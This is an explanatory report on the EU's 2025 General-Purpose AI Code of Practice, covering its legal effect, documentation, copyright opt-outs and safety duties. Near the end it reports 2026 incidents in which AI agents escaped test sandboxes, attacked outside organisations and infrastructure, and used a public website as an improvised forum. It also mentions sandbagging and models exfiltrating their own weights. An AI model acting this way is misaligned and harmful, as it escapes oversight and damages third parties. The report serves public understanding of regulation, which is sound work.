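# The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 and its signatories

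## What the Code is, how it was approved and what it does in law

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters concern all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the most capable ones. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and one, xAI, that has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

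The Code is easily confused with a separate 2026 code on marking AI-generated content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on the Act's transparency requirements. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, makes clear that those signatures belong to the 2026 code.

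### The duties behind the Code

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider, meaning every company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. A provider must:

- write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it current, and supply it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
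- give downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting the opt-outs through which rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the model's training content, on a template from the AI Office.

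Open-source developers are exempt from the first two of these duties if they meet two conditions. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights (the numerical values a model acquires in training) together with information on the model's architecture and use. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. The exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk.

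Article 55 adds duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose AI describe systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. Because capabilities are hard to measure directly, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider above this threshold can still contest the classification by demonstrating from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic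 risk.

Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. Describing the rules in July 2026, the Commission listed the risks as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua.

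Articles 53 and 55 are broadly worded. Article 53 does not specify how a copyright policy should work in practice, and Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. Lawmakers left such details to codes of practice.

### How the Code was written

*Article 56* of the Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating such codes. The Office may invite model providers and national authorities to take part in the drafting, and civil society groups, academics and downstream providers may support it. Thirteen independent experts drafted this Code. They took input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small businesses, AI safety experts and rightsholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

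The Commission published a first draft on 14 November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Consultation on the third draft closed on 30 March. The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the final text came out "more than two months after the original deadline", according to Agence Europe's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice' unveiled in extremis by European Commission*.

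The delay left providers 23 days between seeing the final text and becoming subject to the duties on 2 August 2025. Article 56(9) allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no code was final by that date or if the AI Office found the finished code inadequate.

### Approval under Article 56

After the Code was published, the AI Office and the AI Board still had to assess whether it covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their assessment. The original Article 56(6), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, set this requirement. The AI Board is a body of member-state representatives that advises on applying the Act. The Commission could then approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under powers in an existing law. Such an act would have given the Code "general validity within the Union".

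The Commission issued its opinion on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, and CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* summarises it. The Commission reviewed the Code's 12 commitments and concluded that they "adequately" cover both articles. It found that the Code has clear objectives and practical tools, such as a standard form for documenting a model and appendices on types of risk and ways to mitigate them. It added that signing does not replace a provider's wider obligations under EU law, especially copyright law, and reserved the option to reassess the Code later.

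The Commission accepted the Code even though it has no formal key performance indicators, which Article 56 calls for "as appropriate". It considered the reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, adequate for the time being. The lack of indicators may make it harder for the Commission to evaluate regularly whether the Code achieves its objectives, as the Act also requires.

The AI Board separately assessed whether the Code was adequate. Digital Policy Alert dates both the Board's and the Commission's findings to 1 August 2025, but also records that the Commission's opinion referred to the Board's assessment as a separate document still to come. The outcome is not in doubt, since the European Commission states that it and the Board have both confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance.

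The Commission does not appear to have adopted an implementing act approving the Code. Its page on the Code mentions only the two adequacy findings. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, has since rewritten Article 56(6) and removed the power to adopt one. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lawmakers reasoned in recital 41 of the preamble that codes of practice have limited legal effect, so approval by implementing act is not strictly necessary.

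The rewrite also changed who assesses a code. The AI Office and the Board both did so under the old wording, but now the Commission does it alone, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Since the Act treats the AI Office as a function of the Commission, the main effect is that the Board now only advises. The change does not affect the findings of August 2025, but a revised Code would presumably go through the new procedure. The Commission keeps its power under Article 56(9) to write common rules if a code proves inadequate.

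The amendment removed the formal approval procedure, but Article 53(4) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code. The term probably covers any code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, since Recital 41 allows providers to rely on such codes.

### The legal effect of adherence

Article 53(4) sets out how a provider can show that it complies, and the routes differ in legal weight.

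| Route | What the provider shows | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | That it complies with the standard | Presumption of conformity with the duties that the standard covers |
| The Code | That it adheres to the Code | The provider may rely on this to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard appears |
| Other means | That its own measures are adequate | The Commission assesses them |

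The Code gives providers less legal protection than a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with such a standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duties, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A signatory to the Code can offer its adherence as evidence, but the Commission can weigh that evidence and still find an infringement. The Code itself states that adherence is not in itself "conclusive evidence" of compliance, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* points out. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* stresses that the Code also creates no new binding obligations.

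Following the Code does not give providers a presumption of conformity. Article 53(4) attaches that presumption to harmonised standards only, and lawmakers wrote in Recital 41 of the omnibus that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is therefore wrong to claim that the authorities will presume a company compliant with the Act if it follows the Code.

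The Commission advertises "increased legal certainty" for signatories, whereas the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the Code "does not provide legal certainty". Both can be true. The Commission is comparing signatories with providers who prove compliance in other ways, and it is probably right that signatories have more certainty, since they at least know which measures the Commission has already judged adequate. Crowell & Moring's point is that a signatory can still lose a legal case.

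### What the Commission offers signatories

Most of the practical benefit of signing comes from how the Commission says it will use its discretion. In its questions and answers on signing, the Commission undertakes to focus its enforcement for signatories on monitoring whether they adhere to the Code. If a company does not fully implement every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will not necessarily treat that as a breach, but will consider the company to be acting in good faith and help it to adhere. The Commission gives the example of cybersecurity measures, which take time to put in place.

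Companies that have not signed the Code have more to do to show that they comply with the Act. They must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. The Commission also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A provider that signs only some chapters loses the benefits of signing for the duties covered by the other chapters.

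These undertakings appear on a question-and-answer web page, which the Commission could revise far more easily than it could change the Act. Providers may also sign the Code or withdraw from it at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and if the text changes, signatories will be invited to sign the new version.

### Dates, powers and fines

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

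The omnibus changed none of these dates and left Articles 51, 53, 55 and 101 as they were. It did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, which may explain any impression that the EU delayed the whole AI Act.

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91, and to evaluate a model and require access to it for that purpose under Article 92. Since the same date, it has also been able to order corrective measures under Article 93, up to withdrawal of the model from the market. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints from the public and from downstream providers, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI companies.

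It is unclear whether the Office has enough staff to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The omnibus now entitles the Office to "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but sets no figure. The same law also added to the Office's workload by making it the exclusive supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect business premises. If a company sells both a model and a chatbot that runs on it, the Office will now usually oversee both.

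Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a measure that the Commission has requested, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not itself a ground for a fine, so a signatory that does so risks one only if the same conduct falls under one of the grounds in Article 101.

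When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, Article 101 obliges it to take account of commitments that the provider made under a code of practice. Apart from the right to rely on the Code, this is the only advantage of signing that the Act itself provides. The article does not specify whether the commitments should raise or lower the fine. A company that honoured them could reasonably ask for a lower fine, but would struggle to do so if it had signed and then ignored them. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

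## The transparency and copyright chapters

The Transparency and Copyright chapters each contain one of the Code's 12 commitments. They set out eight measures for meeting the duties in Article 53 of the AI Act, three on documenting a model and five on copyright. A provider that rejects both chapters, as xAI did, must still meet those duties.

### Documenting a model

Most of the transparency chapter consists of a Model Documentation Form, which appears in full in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must have documented everything on the form by the time it places a model on the EU market. It can fill in the form or record the same information in its own format. It must update the documentation when the model changes and keep earlier versions for 10 years after the model goes on the market.

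The form covers the model's distribution, architecture, size, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Many answers are short free text, with a recommended 400 words on the main stages of training and 300 on how the provider obtained and selected its data. For data sources, the provider ticks boxes such as web crawling, user data, private datasets from third parties and synthetic data. It must also describe any methods it used to detect biases or unsuitable material, such as child sexual abuse images. The form sets no minimum standard for those methods, so a provider that used none could report that and still complete the form.

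The Model Documentation Form has no field for test results. Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter requires further documentation only from providers of models with systemic risk.

Measure 1.2 governs who receives the information. Each recipient gets a different selection, and often a different level of detail:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
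| Number of parameters (weights) | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed and days of chip use | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Nothing |
| Types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
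| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

Signatories give downstream providers the documentation items meant for them without being asked. Downstream providers can also request any other information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the AI Act, and the signatory must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. The signatory may still protect its trade secrets, so what it can withhold is open to dispute.

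The AI Office receives information only when it requests it. Each request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the Office's work at the time. The Office sets the deadline. National authorities must make their requests through the Office, and all recipients must keep the information confidential. The public is entitled only to contact details for making requests, although the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing more.

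Measure 1.3 requires signatories to check the quality of their records, keep them as evidence of compliance and protect them from unintended changes. Under the chapter, a company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model only has to document the modification, and the three measures do not apply to open-source models that qualify for the Act's exemption.

### The opt-out in Article 4(3)

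The copyright chapter is based on Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the digital single market. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, without the rightsholder's permission, provided that they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved it. Under Article 4(3), a rightsholder makes this reservation, or opt-out, "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content on the public internet. An AI provider then needs the rightsholder's authorisation to mine the reserved work, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) confirms.

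The EU's highest court has yet to decide whether training a model counts as text and data mining. The question arose in *Like Company*, a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the judges, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considers that the text and data mining exception generally permits training, but advised the Court not to answer the training questions, partly because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The judgment may therefore leave the matter open, although Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) notes that two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending. If the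 Court ruled that the exception does not cover training, providers would generally need permission even from rightsholders who had not opted out.

### The five copyright measures

The copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, begins with a reminder that adherence to the Code "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law.

Measure 1.1 requires each signatory to have a single document setting out its copyright policy for all the general-purpose models it places on the EU market. The signatory must make particular staff responsible for the policy. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary of it.

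**Measure 1.2** limits what a signatory's web crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) may collect. They must not get around paywalls or other effective technical barriers. They must also avoid websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area recognise as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers. This exclusion does not cover a pirate library until a court or public authority there has recognised it as such an infringer.

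**Measure 1.3** covers opt-outs. Signatories must use crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to avoid. The Code specifies the robots.txt standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9309, and later versions that the IETF shows to be workable. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable opt-outs if a European or international standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are technically sound, widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level.

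Those talks have made little progress. CADE reported that the Commission consulted on possible protocols from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. The Commission also planned workshops to produce a list of agreed protocols, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). In *Copyright & AI*, an article for a technology-industry lobby's website, De Champris (2026) reports that the first workshop ended in disagreement in June 2026 and that the Commission delayed the second. De Champris objects that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops and that none of the seven protocols under discussion is fit for purpose. Some of them attach the opt-out to the file as metadata, which websites routinely strip out. Robots.txt remains the only opt-out protocol that the Code names.

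**Measure 1.4** covers model outputs. Signatories must install "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards to stop a model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and must prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, a notice in the documentation satisfies the second requirement. The measure applies whether the signatory builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company.

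**Measure 1.5** requires a contact point for rightsholders and an electronic system for their complaints.

### A publisher opts out

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to publish information about their crawlers and to offer automatic notice of changes, for example through a web feed, because publishers need to know a crawler's name to block it individually. A newspaper publisher that wants to keep its articles out of AI training can add lines to its robots.txt file that name an AI company's crawler and tell it which pages not to fetch. The publisher could block all crawlers without naming any, but that would also turn away search engines.

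From then on, a signatory and any contractor crawling on its behalf must not crawl the listed pages. If the signatory also runs a search engine, the Code encourages but does not require it to ensure the opt-out does not directly harm the publisher's place in the search index.

Articles that the signatory collected before the publisher opted out are less protected. The commitment concerns how crawlers behave when they visit a site, and no measure requires a signatory to delete older copies or retrain a model. The publisher's file also does not affect copies of the articles on other websites.

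A signatory might instead obtain the articles in a dataset that someone else scraped independently, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The robots.txt commitment does not cover that dataset. The Code states only that copyright law, including the rules on opt-outs, still applies to material scraped by third parties. The publisher might therefore have a good case in court but be unable to show a breach of Measure 1.3. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) had criticised the third draft because its commitments dealt mostly with crawled data, and the final text kept that focus.

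If the publisher finds a signatory's crawler in its server logs for the blocked pages, the publisher can complain to the signatory, directly or through an organisation that manages rights collectively. The complaint must be precise and well supported. The signatory must handle it diligently and "within a reasonable time", which the Code does not define. It may disregard a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or identical to one it has already answered from the same rightsholder. The signatory judges its own conduct and the chapter provides no appeal, so a dissatisfied publisher would have to turn to the Commission's public complaints channel or to a national court.

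### The public summary of training data

Neither chapter requires companies to tell a publisher whether they have used its articles. Any such disclosure would come in the public training summary required by Article 53 of the AI Act, for which the Commission published a separate template in July 2025.

The European Commission says that a summary should describe the public and private datasets used to train a model and list all the large public ones. For material scraped from the web, it should name the crawlers, give the collection period, describe the type of content and list the top 10% of the domains scraped. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

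A large newspaper has a fair chance of finding its website on such a list, but a small one may not. Authors cannot look up a particular book. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rightsholders' questions about specific domains. The summary is public, unlike the information on the Model Documentation Form, and the AI Office can check it against the template.

### The rightsholders' objections

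Copyright was among the most contested parts of the Code. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* attributes part of the two-month delay in publication to the difficulty of satisfying both AI developers and the creative industries.

In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), dated 30 July, organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers said they were dissatisfied with the final Code, the training-data template and the Commission's guidelines. They denied that the Code strikes a fair balance or that the template will reveal enough about the works used in training, and asked the Commission to revisit the whole package. In the copy published by European Visual Artists (2025), they wrote of "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". According to Techzine's *European creative sector slams AI code of conduct*, the coalition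 also accused the Commission of putting AI providers' interests ahead of those of rightsholders.

The drafters addressed at least one earlier complaint. Fortune (2025) reported in March that rightsholders objected to the third draft because it no longer required AI companies to disclose how they comply with opt-outs. Signatories to the final Code must publish that information, though not their full copyright policies.

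Some of the remaining objections are to the law rather than the Code. The 2019 directive leaves it to rightsholders to opt out, and the AI Act requires only a summary of training content, so the drafters could not have required prior consent or a full list of works. They could, however, have asked more of signatories that use other people's datasets.

In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament adopted much of the rightsholders' argument and called existing EU law insufficient. The European Commission replied that it is reviewing the 2019 directive, including the effect of the text-and-data-mining exceptions, and will explore new measures on licensing. It described the Code as a flexible instrument that it intends to update, but did not specifically offer to reopen the copyright chapter.

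The Commission is also finishing a study of a possible EU register of opt-outs that would identify works by digital fingerprint. Because a fingerprint identifies the work rather than the website, the register could cover copies republished on other websites, which a publisher's own robots.txt file cannot protect.

### Evidence from 2026

There is little public evidence on whether signatories meet these commitments, partly because they are allowed to keep their copyright policies and model documentation private. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for a Commission consultation in October, complains of "no respect for existing tools" such as robots.txt, but names no company and gives no figures.

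Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports figures from ScalePost, which tracked more than 50 publisher properties. Over 30 days, crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about 1 billion requests, of which only 0.15% were for robots.txt files. This low share does not by itself show misconduct, because one file can cover a whole website, so a crawler can read it once and then fetch many pages. The crawlers still requested robots.txt files about 1.5 million times, or an average of up to 1,000 times a day for each property. The figures do not show whether the crawlers then obeyed the files.

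The same four companies, all signatories, have agreed to support a simpler opt-out. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the proposal to the IETF on 30 October 2026. A publisher could refuse AI training by all participating companies with a single entry in robots.txt, instead of listing each crawler. Anthropic is introducing support now and Google plans to follow in 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" and says the company's existing crawler controls will stay in place. The IETF has not approved the proposal, so Measure 1.3 probably does not yet oblige signatories to honour it.

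Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, called the signal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying scraped material from others or using Common Crawl. The signal also does not cover chatbots that retrieve articles live to answer a question, although Microsoft will let publishers state a preference about live retrieval too. In *Like Company*, Szpunar saw the greater legal risk for AI companies in live retrieval, because a chatbot may infringe a publisher's rights if its answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

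## The safety and security chapter

The Safety and Security chapter contains ten of the Code's 12 commitments. It turns the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act into a procedure that a company follows before releasing a model with systemic risk and for as long as the model stays on the market.

### The Framework and the risk assessment

Under Commitment 1, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. The Framework must also include an estimate of when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached.

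Commitment 2 deals with identifying the risks of a particular model. Appendix 1.4 lists four that every signatory must assess:

- **chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, where a model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause or more damaging;
- **loss of control**, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- **cyber offence**, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
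- **harmful manipulation**, where a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The signatory must look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power, but the signatory decides whether any of them is a systemic risk of its own model. It then writes scenarios of how each identified risk could lead to harm.

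To analyse a risk under Commitment 3, the signatory gathers outside information, tests the model, works out the possible paths to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". Appendix 3 requires testers to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

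### Deciding whether to proceed

The signatory then compares its findings with the criteria in its Framework. For the four compulsory risks, these must include systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability that the Framework links to required safeguards. For instance, a company might set one cyber tier for models that speed up a skilled attacker's work and a higher one for models that can complete a sophisticated attack alone. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

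The signatory must also leave a safety margin in case tests understate what the model can do, its capabilities improve after the assessment, or users get around its safeguards.

In Measure 4.2, the chapter's most demanding promise, a signatory agrees to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. Because the measure covers development and use, it can apply to a model that the signatory runs only internally.

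Each signatory decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The chapter sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe and no common capability limit, although signatories must justify their criteria to the AI Office. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that fixing the criteria in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance when a launch approaches. That is only partly true, because a signatory may revise its Framework. It cannot loosen its criteria in secret, however, because it must record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office the new version.

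### Safeguards and the Security Goal

Commitment 5 requires safety measures that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first.

Commitment 6 concerns theft, leaks and unauthorised access. Each signatory defines a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and have good attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The signatory must also include any other attackers it expects, so whether it prepares for a foreign intelligence service depends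 largely on its own assessment of the threat.

Appendix 4 lists the defences, including multi-factor authentication, encrypted model weights, background checks and regular simulated attacks. It treats a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company as an insider threat, and requires sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce that risk. A signatory can replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same objective. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

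### When outsiders must test the model

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators, in addition to the signatory's teams, to test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory.

A signatory does not need them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the chapter's full assessment, unless it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. An older model qualifies only if the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

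The other exception applies if the signatory searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It can then proceed but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

After release, a signatory must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

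### The timetable for one launch

Suppose that a company notifies the Commission on 7 June 2027 that it has a model with systemic risk, and plans to release the model on 6 September. The chapter would produce this timetable:

| Latest date | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 5 July 2027 | Confirm its Framework, four weeks after the notification |
| 12 July 2027 | Give the AI Office the unredacted Framework, five business days after confirming it |
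| 6 September 2027 | Finish the full risk assessment and give the AI Office the Model Report by the time of release |
| 27 September 2027 | Deliver the full Model Report if the company qualifies for a delay of 15 business days |
| 6 March 2028 | Deliver an updated Model Report if the model is still among the company's most capable |
| 6 September 2028 | Reassess the Framework |

The company must also confirm the Framework at least two weeks before release, in this case by 23 August. This deadline matters only if the company releases the model less than six weeks after notifying the Commission.

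The Model Report required by Commitment 7 explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also describes how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months.

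The company may delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must also promptly send an interim report covering its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The six-monthly update is unnecessary if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its original reasoning, for instance by adding powerful new tools, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

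The chapter lets the company release a model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. The Office may receive the report on the day of release, so it will often be reviewing a model that is already on sale.

The public sees much less. Under Commitment 10, a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary of the report on a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. CSET criticised these limits for reducing public scrutiny of companies' safety practices.

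### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 requires each signatory to decide who manages systemic risk. A company is presumed to comply with Measure 8.1 if it adopts the following arrangement and the arrangement suits its risks. A board committee oversees the work, and executives in charge of research or products manage the risks. Another executive, with no responsibility for either, monitors how they do so. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the system works. The company must also provide "appropriate" resources and promote a "healthy risk culture".

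These terms are open to interpretation. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The chapter also requires "state-of-the-art" methods, meaning those at the forefront of the field and beyond best practice. This standard rises as the field advances.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, shows how officials may read Commitment 8, though it does not bind the courts. It interprets the commitment through its ordinary wording, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. It also applies two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, under which a rule should have practical effect. It sets out priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. On this approach,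 a company that appointed a risk executive but gave that person no staff or information would probably fail to meet the commitment.

### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 gives signatories fixed deadlines for what Article 55 merely requires "without undue delay". The time allowed for the first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

| Harm to which the model directly or indirectly led | Deadline |
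|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

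Signatories do not have to file a separate report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss can still require a signatory to reassess its Framework or update a Model Report. The AI Act itself has no near-miss category, as *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

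Under Measure 9.3, both companies, as signatories, appear to have had five days to report these breaches. But the chapter's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and Article 3(49) does not list cyberattacks as a separate category of serious incident. A breach qualifies only if it leads to one of the harms listed there, such as serious harm to property. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Whether Anthropic's incidents were reportable probably depends on how much harm the three organisations suffered.

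OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. It is unclear whether Anthropic filed a formal report on its own cases. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes two further incidents that OpenAI did not formally report. In the first, according to independent security researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. In the second, agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

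Hennis wrote that OpenAI had filed a report on the German website, but Euractiv is probably the better source because it had a Commission spokesperson's account of the RubyGems case. Euractiv inferred from the pattern that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report fairly narrowly. To make reporting easier, the chapter states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but companies still have commercial reasons not to report ambiguous cases.

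Another legal difficulty is that the incidents took place during testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so much may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Code covers testing more clearly, since signatories commit to assessing risks and tracking incidents throughout a model's life, including before release, but this commitment does not give the Commission power to fine them if the Act does not apply.

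### The Commission's questions

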